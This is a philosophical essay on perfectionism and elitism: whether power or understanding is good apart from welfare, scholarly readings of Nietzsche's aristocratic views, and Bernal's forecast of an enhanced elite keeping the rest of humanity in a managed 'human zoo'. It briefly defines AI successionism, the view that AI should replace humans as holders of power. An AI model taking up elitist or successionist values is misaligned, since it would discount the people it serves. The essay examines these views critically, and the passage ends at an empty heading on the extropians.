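# Power and intellectual excellence as values in transhumanist and elitist ethics

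## Valuing power or understanding instead of welfare

Some ethical theories hold that power, understanding or achievement is good in itself, whether or not it improves anyone's life. Thomas Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, counts Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Marx and Nietzsche among the adherents of this idea. Related ideas appear more recently in transhumanism, the movement to extend human capacities through technology, and in AI successionism, the view that AI systems should replace humans as the holders of power, even against human interests.

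Suppose a charitable fund has money for only one grant. It can pay for treatment that eases the pain of several thousand people, or it can support a mathematician for the ten years she needs to finish a great proof. The proof will never have a practical use, only a few dozen specialists will ever follow it, and she would be just as content teaching. The case for treating the patients is easy to state, but it is harder to say whether there is any reason at all to fund the mathematician.

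### Welfare and excellence

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Welfarism is the view that only welfare is good in itself. Ben Bramble, in *Welfarism*, states it as a claim about possible worlds, meaning complete histories of the universe. The claim is that how individuals fare fully determines which of two worlds is better. On the strictest version, one world can be better than another only if somebody is in some way better off in it. A welfarist of this kind values the proof only for what it does for the mathematician and her readers.

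There are good reasons to hold this view. Many people feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Most of the obvious goods, such as health and prosperity, also seem good mainly because they improve lives. Anyone who disagrees faces a difficult challenge, which Bramble takes from Simon Keller, to explain why we should make some people worse off to uphold a value that does no one any good. The patients' families could see a grant for the proof as fetishism.

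Great art provides the best-known reason to doubt that value always depends on welfare. Susan Wolf argues, in Bramble's account, that no single great work leaves its audience better off overall, because there is so much great art that another novel or film just as good would have taken its place. Yet the works are valuable. Bramble answers that each great work confers its own kind of benefit, so without Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* many people would be worse off in one respect. That seems right for a famous painting. It is less convincing for a proof that hardly anyone will read, because an admirer would think the proof more valuable than its real but tiny benefit suggests.

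Perfectionism is any theory on which excellence, such as knowledge, achievement, creativity or power, is good in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys or wants it. The broad form may just list the excellences. The narrow form derives them from human nature, so that knowledge, for instance, is good because reason is fundamental to what humans are. The broad form can also value things beyond human lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), some people believe that great achievements in art and science have value beyond any effect on anyone's life.

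Narrow perfectionism is meant to explain why certain things are good, whereas broad perfectionism only lists them. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, a translation of a 2007 essay, describes why this explanation is hard to give. The essential human properties can't simply be those that distinguish humans from other species, because some of those, like making fire, are morally trivial. It is more plausible that they are the properties that explain the rest of human behaviour, much as gold's atomic structure explains its colour and weight. But the fact that a property is essential implies nothing about value without the further principle that developing one's essential properties is good. Perfectionists also can't identify the essential properties by asking which ones are worth developing, because the theory then becomes the tautology that it is good to develop what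 it is good to develop.

### Good for someone and good in itself

A welfarist can still put some weight on the proof by adopting an objective list theory of welfare, which counts things such as knowledge or friendship as benefiting even a person who doesn't enjoy them. The proof may then be good for the mathematician. The welfarist and the perfectionist would agree that knowledge matters, but disagree about whether it matters apart from being good for the knower. Their disagreement is clearest when pursuing excellence harms the person who pursues it. A scientist who wrecks her health and happiness for a discovery may have an excellent life even though it doesn't go well for her.

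Chris Heathwood (2010) points out that when someone gets something that is good for her, this is usually a good thing too, so it is easy to miss the difference between the two judgements. He separates both from the question of what makes a life morally good, since wicked people can prosper.

Some philosophers doubt that "good for" names a separate kind of value. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that to call pleasure good for me can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that my having it is. *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'* (Hurka 2021) revives the challenge by comparing two arguments. In the first, people ought to promote what is simply good, only what is good for individuals is simply good, and only pleasure is good for individuals, so people ought to promote only pleasure. The second skips "good for" and starts from the premises that people ought to promote what is simply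 good and that only pleasure is simply good. Both reach the same conclusion, which suggests that "good for" adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Moore assumes what he sets out to prove, that plain "good" can express every judgement of value, and so misses that welfare is good for somebody in particular.

The fund's directors don't need to wait for this dispute to end. If Hurka is right, a welfarist can restate her view as a short list of simple goods, each a state of an individual that the individual enjoys or wants. The perfectionist has a longer list, and the directors still have to decide whether the proof belongs on it.

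### Four questions for any such theory

Deciding that the proof is good in itself leaves most of the theory unwritten. Its defender has to answer four questions:

- Which things are good?
- How much of the good does a given life or work contain?
- How do the amounts in different lives combine into an overall value?
- Which beings count?

People often confuse valuing excellence with pursuing only one's own. Hurka (2014) admits in *five questions about normative ethics* that it took him a long time to see that perfectionism can require each person to promote everyone's development, not just her own. Some versions are egoistic, but the value of knowledge doesn't determine whose knowledge a person should pursue.

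Elitism usually enters a theory through the way it combines the value of different lives. The simplest rule adds lives up with equal weight, so that a rise from 9 to 10 on a scale of excellence counts the same as a rise from 99 to 100. A weighted rule gives each further step more value the higher a person already is on the scale, so a life with twice the excellence has more than twice the value. The most extreme rule, maximax, is to make the best life or lives as excellent as possible, whatever happens to the rest. Other views use lexical priority, in which any amount of one good outweighs every amount of another.

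Elitism is the view that the excellence of the best people counts for more than its amount alone would warrant, or is the only excellence that counts. This definition covers both maximax and the weighted rule, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word for more extreme views. Someone can believe that knowledge is good in itself without being an elitist, by giving each unit of knowledge the same weight whether it lies in a child's first grasp of long division or in a great proof. It is also logically possible to be an elitist about welfare and demand that society maximise the happiness of its happiest members. Hurka finds that idea wholly implausible, but he thinks the parallel claim about excellence has a real, if disturbing, appeal. Excellence and elitism therefore have an affinity, but elitists still need a separate argument for the way they combine the excellence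 of different people.

If a talented few can turn money into far more knowledge than others can, even the equal-weight rule favors giving them the money, and in principle it could require sacrificing people of little potential for people of great potential. Whether it does so in practice depends on how unequal people's talents are and on whether one person's gain is another's loss. The nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green thought that inequality held back the rich as well as the poor. If he was right, a perfectionist should want less inequality.

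Critics also call objective list theories elitist for saying that certain things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. This complaint is about how much authority people's own tastes should have, not about giving the best lives extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can accept an objective list theory and still forbid all paternalistic interference.

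A view can also be elitist about which beings count morally. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. On the hierarchical view, moral status rises with mental capacity, while on the threshold view, all beings above some level of capacity have it equally. Again, someone who values knowledge highly can hold either view. Narrow perfectionism need not apply only to humans. Nietzsche's will to power is a basic drive to grow, master and overcome resistance. On one reading that Hurka discusses, humans share this drive with molluscs and even stones, in different degrees.

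### Power as ability, power over others, and understanding

"Power" can mean ability (power-to) or control of other people (power-over), and the two meanings have very different moral consequences. Thomas Hobbes defined power in the first sense, as a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good, and Hanna Pitkin traced the word to French and Latin verbs for being able. The sociologist Max Weber used the second sense, defining power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. So did the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), which collects these definitions, reports a dispute over whether power-over is a kind of power-to, the ability to impose one's will, or a separate concept.

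Everybody can gain power-to, or ability, at once, as when a whole population learns to read. Power-over, or control over others, requires someone to be controlled. A theorist who counts power-over as good therefore makes subordination part of the good, whereas for a theorist who counts ability as good, domination is only something that some people may use their abilities to achieve.

Hobbes's definition also doesn't support perfectionism about power, which holds that power is good in itself. He defines power as a means, and means get their value from what they obtain. Hannah Arendt did treat power as an end in itself. She wasn't praising domination, because by "power" she meant the human ability to act in concert, which she distinguished from force and violence.

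The choice of a measure can again blur the distinction between power-to and power-over. In one of Hurka's examples, a person who redirects all human activity for centuries exercises more power than a person who ties a shoelace, because he changes more of the world. He makes those changes by steering everyone else, so a theorist who began by valuing power-to ends up admiring power-over, even though the measure seems to be one of ability.

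Understanding must similarly be distinguished from performance. A student can memorize the great proof and write it out as accurately as the mathematician without understanding why its central step is needed. For someone who values understanding, correct answers, test scores and publications are only evidence of it, and sometimes poor evidence, though outsiders may be tempted to rank people by them because they can be counted. Someone who values achievement may care about the finished work for its own sake, but would presumably want it to come from the person's own skill.

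### Aristotle and Spinoza

Aristotle identified the human good through the characteristic activity of human beings, which he took to be the exercise of reason. In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he ranked contemplation above every other activity, calling it the most self-sufficient and the closest to the life of the gods. In the *Politics* he argued that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow other people's reasoning but could not deliberate for themselves, and were better off with a master. His defense of slavery doesn't follow from the high value of contemplation. It requires the further claims that some human beings cannot deliberate, which is false of the people his contemporaries enslaved, and that those with less reason should serve those with more. His case also rested partly on the supposed benefit to the slave, although elsewhere in the *Politics*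 he conceded that a master rules chiefly in his own interest.

Baruch Spinoza wrote in his *Ethics* (1677) that he meant the same thing by virtue and power. He defined this power as a person's ability to bring about what follows from his own nature, and its highest form is understanding. This is power-to, and Spinoza drew egalitarian conclusions from it: the greatest good of those who pursue virtue is common to all, and all can enjoy it equally. One person's understanding does not reduce another's and may well increase it. Spinoza did not extend this equality to animals. He granted that they feel, but held that humans may use them as they please because their natures differ from ours.

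### What evidence can establish

Facts, including facts about human nature, have no implications for value without a further principle. Nietzsche's texts can show what he believed but not whether he was right. Thought experiments like the fund bring out judgements that a theory has to fit or explain away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, welfare theorists of every school ultimately have only such reflective judgements to work from, and these can be mistaken. Formal results show that certain principles cannot all be true, without settling which one to give up. Similarly, anyone who ties moral status to reasoning ability has to accept what follows for infants.

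The history of ranking people by intelligence bears on how far to trust those who do the ranking, but it doesn't show that their theories are false, since people can abuse true theories too. Experiments can show how much weight people or language models give to ability, but not how much they should give it. Still, tracing a judgement to a prejudice gives a reason to discount it. Data on inequality can test factual premises, such as the claim that everyone's knowledge will grow faster if society concentrates its resources on the gifted. Such data would not count against the view of an elitist who would favour the gifted even if total knowledge fell.

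## What Nietzsche's texts say about power and rank

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) comes closer than any other major philosopher to the elitist view that we should favour the gifted even if total knowledge fell, but scholars disagree about whether he held it. He wrote aphorisms and polemics instead of treatises, and several of his most famous remarks about power come from notebooks he never published.

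### The main passages

In *The Greek State*, an essay he drafted in 1871, Nietzsche wrote that slavery is part of the essence of a culture, because artists are free to work only if other people do more than their share of the labour of staying alive. He concluded that the misery of the many has to grow so that a few can make art. He called this a cruel truth and compared it to the vulture that tears at Prometheus's liver, so he didn't expect lovers of culture to be comfortable with it.

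Nietzsche never published the essay, and some scholars set it aside as a youthful mistake. Church (2024), in *Nietzsche's Early Perfectionism*, thinks they dismiss it too easily, although he accepts that it looks like unambiguous evidence for an aristocratic politics. On a milder reading, Nietzsche is attacking liberal culture, not liberal institutions, and looking for modern practices that could serve the same functions as slavery and war. This is hard to reconcile with a sentence in which he calls for more misery.

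*Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874), which Nietzsche did publish, is less brutal but more general. In section 6 he declares that humanity's only task is to work continually at producing great individuals. He says people give their lives the highest value by living for the benefit of the rarest and most valuable specimens rather than for the majority, who are individually the least valuable. He bases this on plants and animals, where he thinks a species matters for its highest specimens and not for the well-being of the mass.

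Readers who call Nietzsche a political elitist usually cite the opening sections of the last chapter of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). Fossen's *Nietzsche's Aristocratism Revisited* quotes one of these, section 257, at length. In it, Nietzsche claims that every elevation of the human type has been the work of an aristocratic society and always will be. Such a society, he writes, believes that people differ in worth, and it needs slavery "in some sense or other". Its rulers look down on their subjects, and this gives them a feeling he calls the pathos of distance. Without this feeling, he says, human beings would never have come to want a similar distance within their own souls by rising above what they already are.

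In section 258 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche says a healthy aristocracy regards itself as the meaning and highest justification of society. It accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people, whom it reduces to incomplete human beings, slaves and instruments. In section 259 he argues that refraining from injury and exploitation is good manners among people of similar strength. But he thinks a society that made this its basic principle would be denying life, because life is will to power. Section 260 contrasts master morality, in which the powerful call themselves good and everyone else bad, with slave morality, in which the oppressed call the powerful evil. Under master morality, the powerful recognise duties only to their peers.

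Parts of these sections describe what aristocrats believe, which leaves a little doubt about what Nietzsche himself believed. But only a little, because he calls the aristocracy that accepts these sacrifices healthy, and the claim about every future elevation is his own.

In section 6 of the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche asks whether morality might be to blame if the human type never reaches its highest possible power and splendour. At the end of the first essay, he adds that the good of the majority and the good of the few are opposite standpoints on value.

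In section 2 of *The Antichrist* (written in 1888, published in 1895), Nietzsche says that the good is whatever heightens the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself. He describes happiness as the feeling of gaining power and overcoming resistance. He adds that the weak and the failures should perish, and that others should help them to do so. In section 57, which discusses the caste order in the Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu code, he writes that nature itself divides people into the most spiritual, those strong in muscle and temperament, and the mediocre majority. But he also says that a high culture needs the mediocre as its base, and that exceptional people have a duty to be gentler with the mediocre than with themselves.

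### Claims that appear only in the notebooks

Nietzsche did not write a book called *The Will to Power*. His sister Elisabeth and his friend Heinrich Köselitz assembled it from his notebooks, and it first appeared in 1901. Three well-known claims come from this material:

- If life itself is will to power, then nothing in life has value except the degree of power.
- Power is an objective measure of value, and someone might try to build a numerical scale of it.
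- The world is will to power and nothing besides.

Nietzsche's notebooks may contain ideas he was trying out or had already given up. For example, Brian Leiter reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* that the scholar Mazzino Montinari showed that by the spring of 1887 Nietzsche had discarded the passage describing the world as nothing but will to power. His editors still printed it as the conclusion of *The Will to Power*.

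Nietzsche's elitism appears in his published works as well as his notebooks. In one note he calls the herd a mere means, and he published much the same thought in 1874 and 1886. The notebooks matter more for the theory that power is the standard for measuring everything else. Leiter holds that Nietzsche presents power as an objective criterion of value only in the notebooks. Section 2 of *The Antichrist* is awkward for Leiter's view, since Nietzsche prepared it for publication and defines the good by power in it. But he doesn't argue for the definition in that section or derive it from a fact about life, and that derivation is found only in the notebooks.

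### The will to power as the overcoming of resistance

In the published books, Nietzsche uses the will to power mainly to explain human behaviour. Sometimes he goes further and writes that life is will to power, or that such a will operates in all events. Leiter gives several reasons for not taking these stronger claims at face value. Nietzsche complains in *The Antichrist* that humanity's supreme values lack the will to power, and in *Twilight of the Idols* that liberal institutions undermine it, but nothing could lack a will that operates in all events. He also said almost nothing about the idea when he reviewed his career in *Ecce Homo* or when he wrote new prefaces for his earlier books in 1886.

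Nietzsche's only published argument for the universal doctrine, in section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, is conditional. If one basic form of will could explain the whole life of our drives, he writes, we would have the right to define all active force as will to power. Maudemarie Clark points out that the argument assumes that the will is a cause, which Nietzsche denies elsewhere. She thinks he was being ironic and illustrating how philosophers project their own values onto nature. Hurka takes the section at face value, as Nietzsche's way of finding out what is essential to us.

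Bernard Reginster argued in 2006 that the will to power is the will to overcome resistance, and that it always accompanies some more particular desire. A chess player wants to win, but she also wants an opponent who can stop her. Once she can beat everyone at her club, she needs stronger opponents, so no victory satisfies her for long. Reginster's reading fits the definition of happiness in *The Antichrist*. It also helps explain why Nietzsche thought great achievement requires suffering, since anyone who wants to overcome resistance has to want something that frustrates her.

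Power in Reginster's sense doesn't have to be power over anyone. The mathematician in the earlier example exercises it by working alone on a difficult proof. But other people also resist, and Reginster's account gives an ambitious person no reason to seek resistance in proofs rather than in people.

John Richardson describes power differently, as the tendency of each drive to redirect the other drives towards its own ends. Leiter thinks this version fits Nietzsche's psychology somewhat better. But it is hard to reconcile with a passage in the *Genealogy* in which every animal strives for the greatest feeling of power, because wanting a feeling differs from wanting control over one's other drives.

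### Nietzsche's higher people

According to Leiter, Nietzsche's favourite examples of "higher" human beings are Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself. Napoleon looks out of place among the artists, but many people in the nineteenth century considered him a genius, and he created a legal and administrative order as well as winning battles. The overhuman of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85) almost disappears from the later books. Leiter finds five marks of the higher type in Nietzsche's descriptions:

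- **Solitude.** Higher people keep away from the crowd and treat those they meet as a means, an obstacle or a temporary resting place.
- **A unifying project.** They look for heavy responsibilities and organise their lives around one long task, as Goethe did.
- **Health.** By this Nietzsche means resilience. He was ill for much of his adult life and still called himself healthy at bottom, because he had turned his illness to use.
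- **Affirmation of life.** They would gladly live the same life over and over for eternity. Someone who would repeat everything except her first marriage does not qualify.
- **Self-reverence.** They are certain of their own worth and set their own standards, whatever others think.

Leiter thinks that the five marks together are enough to make someone a higher type, but that no single one is obviously necessary. Two of them are poor tests on their own. Kant had an extraordinarily unified career, but Nietzsche called him a catastrophic spider. A shallow and complacent person might be happy to repeat her life forever, while a Goethe born after the Holocaust would have to will the Holocaust again to do the same.

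Scholars also disagree about how many people could join this group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Ethics* limits the ideal to people whose psychological and physical nature makes them capable of it. James Conant, whose argument Fossen accepts, thinks that greatness for Nietzsche is not a natural gift and that nobody is excluded from the start, though few people achieve it. Conant's reading is difficult to accept as a general account because Nietzsche believed that each person has a largely fixed constitution, as Leiter documents at length.

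### Hurka's reconstruction

Thomas Hurka's 2007 essay develops these scattered remarks into a theory, starting with Nietzsche's view that the good consists of excellences centred on power and strength. Hurka considers it uncontroversial that Nietzsche is a perfectionist, but leaves open whether Nietzsche derives his values from a claim about human nature. If he does, his claims conflict, because he often writes as if everyone always seeks as much power as possible, yet he also describes people who choose resentment over developing their abilities. Hurka recommends dropping the claim about what everyone seeks. In his account, people exercise power whenever they try to impose any goal on the world, and some actions exercise more power than others.

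The next step is consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Nietzsche accepts none of the usual prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would do more good. When he discusses promises, for example, he admires the long and unbroken will of the person who can make one, and shows no interest in a duty to keep them. An act can therefore contribute to the good as an exercise of strength, as well as through its later effects.

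Hurka argues that Nietzsche combines the excellence of different people by maximax, which counts only the best lives. He cites evidence from *Schopenhauer as Educator* through to the late works. He considers a gentler version, in which society would help the second-best once it could do nothing more for the best, but he sees no sign that Nietzsche gives any value to the achievements of inferior people. Maximax calls for inequality even among equally talented people, since society could pick a few at random and devote all its resources to them.

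This interpretation makes sense of Nietzsche's odd remarks about selfishness, such as his claim in *Twilight of the Idols* that selfishness is worth as much as the person who has it. If only the excellence of the best people matters, they should pursue their own excellence and respect that of their peers, and everyone else should make sacrifices for them. Hurka concludes that Nietzsche is not an egoist, because he gives everyone the same goal, which for most people is someone else's greatness.

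According to Hurka, Nietzsche judges how excellent a life is by two formal features of its goals, not by their content. One is extent, meaning how far a goal reaches in time and how many people it affects. The other is unity, the degree to which a person's many different aims serve a single dominant one. Nietzsche despised narrow specialists, so the aims have to be varied as well as unified.

Hurka shows one possible way to measure unity. Each achieved goal earns one point, plus another for every goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals then score 7. If six of them serve the seventh directly, the main goal scores 7 and the others 1 each, for a total of 13. If the main goal instead depends on two others, each of which depends on two more, the four lowest goals score 1 each, the middle two 3 each and the highest 7, for a total of 17. A refinement gives extra points for variety,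 so that ten different means count for more than ten repetitions of the same one. Hurka offers this system to show that the goods in a theory of this kind can be measured, and doesn't attribute it to Nietzsche.

A purely formal measure has results that many admirers of excellence would dislike. Golf could score very well, since it requires complex means to a trivial end. So could a well-organised campaign of conquest, because cruelty and kindness make no difference to the score. Nietzsche also breaks with Plato and Aristotle by giving knowledge no value of its own. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he says that the falsehood of a belief is no objection to it, and asks how far the belief promotes life. On Hurka's reading, he could admire the mathematician's ten years of work on her proof as an achievement, but the proof's truth would add nothing to the value of that achievement.

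The formal measure also seems to give a very high score to the people who started the slave revolt in morality, Nietzsche's name for the process by which the weak persuaded the strong to accept their values, because they changed millions of lives over many centuries. Hurka suggests that, to avoid this result, Nietzsche could mark their achievement down either because it came from resentment, which takes its goals from other people instead of from a well-integrated self, or because its purpose was to hold back the excellent. Hurka admits that Nietzsche never clearly adopts either solution.

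### Can the texts support this theory?

Several interpreters have tried to read Nietzsche without maximax. Walter Kaufmann thought that Nietzsche cared only about the best because Nietzsche considered most lives worth nothing, so adding them up would still give zero. One notebook entry supports this reading. Hurka argues against it by citing section 258 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where the aristocracy has to reduce people to incomplete beings. Nobody can reduce a person who has nothing to lose, so the passage implies that the many could achieve some excellence and that the aristocracy should deny it to them.

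Conant argues that the great individuals of *Schopenhauer as Educator* are examples for everyone to learn from, and that translating Nietzsche's word *Exemplar* as "specimen" misleads readers by making it sound biological. Hurka damages this argument by pointing out that Conant stops quoting just before Nietzsche contrasts the valuable few with the worthless majority, and that he omits a page comparing humanity with plant and animal species. On that page Nietzsche uses *Exemplar* three times for plants and animals, including ordinary ones.

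In *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, Donald Rutherford (2018) argues that the texts support neither an objective good that consists in maximising power nor a single goal for all agents, and that a theory of this kind conflicts with Nietzsche's whole approach to morality. He uses the word perfectionism for a different idea, that a noble person projects an ideal of life, values it for its own sake and judges other things by it. This ideal is the individual's own and can't be shared with others, so it is not a common standard of human perfection.

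Some of Nietzsche's best-known remarks support Rutherford's reading. In *Beyond Good and Evil* Nietzsche attacks moralities addressed to everyone, and Zarathustra teaches that a genuine virtue belongs to one person alone. The passages Hurka uses to show that inferior people should sacrifice themselves are also less direct than he suggests. In section 265 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, for example, Nietzsche attributes to the noble soul the faith that other beings must sacrifice themselves for it, but he doesn't tell those others to agree. *Schopenhauer as Educator* is the hardest text for Rutherford, because in it Nietzsche tells ordinary readers to live for the sake of people greater than themselves. Hurka can also point to Zarathustra's praise for those who perish to prepare the way for the overhuman.

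Leiter agrees with Hurka that Nietzsche rejects conventional morality because it fails to make the highest people as excellent as possible, apparently without regard for what the rest would lose. But Leiter treats this standard, maximax, as the implicit structure of Nietzsche's judgements, not as a rule that tells people what to do. Nietzsche thought that unconscious drives largely determine how people act, so he had little use for a code of conduct.

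Leiter is less satisfied with power as the standard. Solitude, self-reverence and a willingness to live one's life again are not ordinarily forms of power, and interpreters can call them power only by stretching the word to cover whatever Nietzsche admired. Simon Robertson also doubts that power is central. *Os riscos de se tentar conferir plena cidadania teórica ao pensamento ético* (Lopes, 2022) describes Robertson's 2020 book as separating excellence, which only exceptional individuals can reach, from flourishing, which far more people want and can have. On his view, conventional morality threatens both, so Nietzsche's criticism should also interest people who cannot reach the excellence of a Goethe.

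Leiter's compromise seems to fit the texts best. Concern for the highest people appears in almost every period of Nietzsche's work, and no interpreter has explained it away. The texts give much less support to the idea that all the excellences share a single quantity called power, or that everyone has a duty to maximise it. Hurka himself observes that the formal marks of excellence don't require maximax.

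### From "all life seeks power" to "power is good"

In a 1983 book, Richard Schacht tries to show that Nietzsche had a good reason to think power was the only thing of value, if he did think so. Schacht compares life to a vast game, the only one there is, whose nature is will to power. He says the nature of the game supplies the standard for judging everything in it. Leiter answers that all life also obeys the laws of physics, and nothing about value follows from that.

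Leiter thinks that Schacht needs something like the argument John Stuart Mill gave for utilitarianism in 1861. Mill argued that we show that happiness is desirable by showing that people desire it, just as we show that a thing is visible by showing that people see it. The comparison fails because "visible" means that people can see a thing, while "desirable" here means that they ought to desire it, and many people desire things they ought not to. The argument makes the same mistake if power replaces happiness.

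A defender can repair the argument with a principle that many philosophers find plausible, that nothing is valuable for a person who could never care about it. It then runs as follows:

1. Something is valuable for a person only if she is capable of desiring it.
2. People are capable of desiring only power.
3. Something is valuable for people.
4. Therefore power, and nothing else, is valuable for people.

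This version is valid, but its second premise is very strong. Even if everyone who ever lived had desired only power, it would not follow that they could desire nothing else. It is also implausible that people desire only power, and Nietzsche's remarks about people and values that lack the will to power suggest that he didn't believe it.

The conclusion also doesn't establish the elitist's maximax principle, which needs a separate defence. It is about what is valuable for each person, so it belongs to a theory of welfare. If my power is good for me and Napoleon's is good for him, I still have no reason to give up mine so that he can have more.

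Paul Katsafanas (2013) tries to ground value in the nature of action. Some activities have an aim that anyone who engages in them must share. Many philosophers say that belief aims at truth, for instance, so a false belief fails by a standard that comes with believing. Katsafanas follows Reginster in arguing that all action aims at overcoming resistance. If he is right, everyone who acts is committed to that standard and cannot reject it without ceasing to act. This improves on Mill, because the aim is more than something people happen to want.

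Andrew Huddleston (2017) argues that the account is implausible, and Leiter finds his criticism convincing. The claim about action is hard to reconcile with ordinary life. A woman who sits down because her feet hurt seems to want less resistance. Katsafanas could say that the aim is present but very weak, or that it belongs to her drives rather than her conscious plans. But the weaker or better hidden the aim is, the less she can learn from it about how to live. David Enoch objects to all theories of this type that people can ask whether an aim is worth having even when they can't escape it. Since each person's action aims at overcoming the resistance that she herself meets, Katsafanas's standard also gives her no more reason than Schacht's to sacrifice herself for Goethe.

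Philippa Foot suggested in 1973 that Nietzsche was appealing to something more modest, a common tendency to admire people of exceptional strength and independence much as people admire works of art. Leiter replies that, on Nietzsche's own account, the weak invented their morality to hold such people down, so Nietzsche could hardly have expected them to welcome the success of the strong. The weak may well both admire and envy the strong.

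Leiter himself thinks Nietzsche didn't believe in any objective values, including objective facts about who is higher or lower. On this reading, if someone is told that morality prevents the highest human greatness and answers "So much the better for morality", Nietzsche has no further argument to offer. Leiter attributes Nietzsche's passionate tone, which may suggest a belief in objective values, to his frustration at having almost no readers and his doubts that argument changes people.

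### What Nietzsche permits, and whether it is politics

In the published works, Nietzsche allows the strong to use the many as instruments and to sacrifice them in large numbers. He sees no general duty to relieve their suffering, and in *The Antichrist* he wants the weakest to perish. But he doesn't recommend cruelty to everyone who is mediocre, and he recognizes a duty to treat them gently. In a notebook entry he writes that the ideas of the herd should rule in the herd but not reach beyond it, so ordinary people may keep their morality as long as they don't impose it on exceptional people such as a future Goethe.

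It isn't obvious why morality should harm a future Goethe. If great artists need to suffer, a morality concerned with their well-being could make an exception for them. Leiter answers for Nietzsche that the surrounding culture does the damage. A gifted young person who grows up believing that suffering is bad and comfort good will put her energy into avoiding hardship. Foot asked how anyone could look at the modern world and conclude that it had too much pity. Poverty surely prevents more great work than compassion does. Leiter thinks she misses Nietzsche's point, which is about what people believe in, not how they behave, but he concedes that nobody has properly explored the psychology. Nietzsche offered little beyond his own case and those of a few other geniuses.

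The Danish critic Georg Brandes introduced Nietzsche to a wide audience in 1888 and called his outlook "aristocratic radicalism", a description Nietzsche approved. Those who read Nietzsche politically take the phrase literally. Bruce Detwiler, whom Leiter considers the most careful of them, relies heavily on *The Greek State* and on later passages that seem to have political implications. Others cite the caste system in *The Antichrist*. Thomas Brobjer objects that Nietzsche's only other published discussion of the Laws of Manu is highly critical, and that he praises them in *The Antichrist* to make Christianity look worse. Nietzsche even presents the claim that nature creates the castes as an example of a holy lie.

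Leiter prefers the apolitical reading, on which Nietzsche wanted to change the minds of a few gifted readers and had no theory of the state. In *Schopenhauer as Educator* he mocks people who think serving the state is their highest duty, and Zarathustra calls the state the coldest of all cold monsters. Unlike political philosophers from Hobbes to Mill, Nietzsche doesn't discuss what makes a government legitimate or when it may use force.

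Fossen applies the apolitical reading to the most difficult text, section 257 of *Beyond Good and Evil*. He stresses that Nietzsche credits aristocratic society, not the aristocratic class, with elevating humanity. Five sections later, Nietzsche describes how an aristocracy runs out of enemies and loses its discipline, after which independent individuals appear. The inner struggle that Nietzsche admires in his own time is possible only after the old hierarchy has collapsed and people have inherited the values of both masters and slaves. Fossen also argues that the slavery Nietzsche still demands is an attitude, a willingness to treat other people, and parts of oneself, as mere means.

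Fossen makes a good case that Nietzsche wasn't proposing to bring back a ruling caste. That case is less reassuring about how the strong should treat everyone else, since a person can regard others as tools without owning them. Nietzsche's remark that an aristocratic society will always be necessary also still needs explaining. On the apolitical reading, Nietzsche has no programme for government, but he still ranks people and is still indifferent to what the lower ranks lose.

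## What transhumanists and advocates of AI succession have written

Nietzsche hoped to produce greater human beings mainly through education and culture. Later writers with similar hopes turned to technology, which could one day divide humanity into groups with very different abilities, so they had to say what would happen to the people left behind.

### Bernal's human zoo

J. D. Bernal gave one of the earliest answers. *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015) describes him as an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist with great faith in reason and radical new technology. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal (1929) imagined people settling in space and replacing much of their bodies with machinery. He expected science to eventually provide enough food and comfort for everyone, and wondered what people would live for after that. He suggested that our ancestors learned to think in order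 to survive, and that thinking may become what we live for. But he also pointed out that more fish stayed in the sea than ever came out of it, apparently meaning that most people might not take part in this change.

Bernal describes how humanity might divide. Scientists begin by advising governments. As psychology improves, advice becomes more effective than force, and real power passes to the advisers. They keep everyone else fed, occupied and in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". Meanwhile the scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, start altering their own bodies. By the time the others realise how much has changed, they can no longer do anything about it.

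He saw two ways this could end. If the earth had no room for both groups, the altered people would reduce the numbers of the rest until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the altered people left for space, the others could keep the earth as a "human zoo", managed so intelligently that they never found out anyone was observing and experimenting on them.

Bernal presents this as a forecast, not a plan. He gives the general transformation about an even chance, and he offers two reasons why humanity might not divide. The first is that nobody can tell which infants will become geniuses, so finding the minds science needs requires educating everyone. The second is that most scientists believe they are serving humanity, and the idea of abandoning it would shock them. He thinks these obstacles will weaken with time. He ends the chapter by asking whether people will turn away from such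 a future because it offends their earliest desires, or change their desires to suit it.

Still, the chapter shows that he admired the pursuit of knowledge, which he imagines as humanity's purpose. He mentions, and doesn't dispute, a view in which the people who pursue it are "the humanity that counts". The others, if they survive, live in comfort without knowing the truth about their situation.

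Anyone who thinks welfare consists only of pleasant experiences will find it hard to object to the zoo, because its inhabitants may have plenty of them. An objector has to think that understanding one's situation, or running one's own life, is good for a person or good in itself. A perfectionist can therefore object as strongly as anyone, provided she cares about the excellence of the other nine-tenths as well as the scientists'.

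### Max More and the extropians

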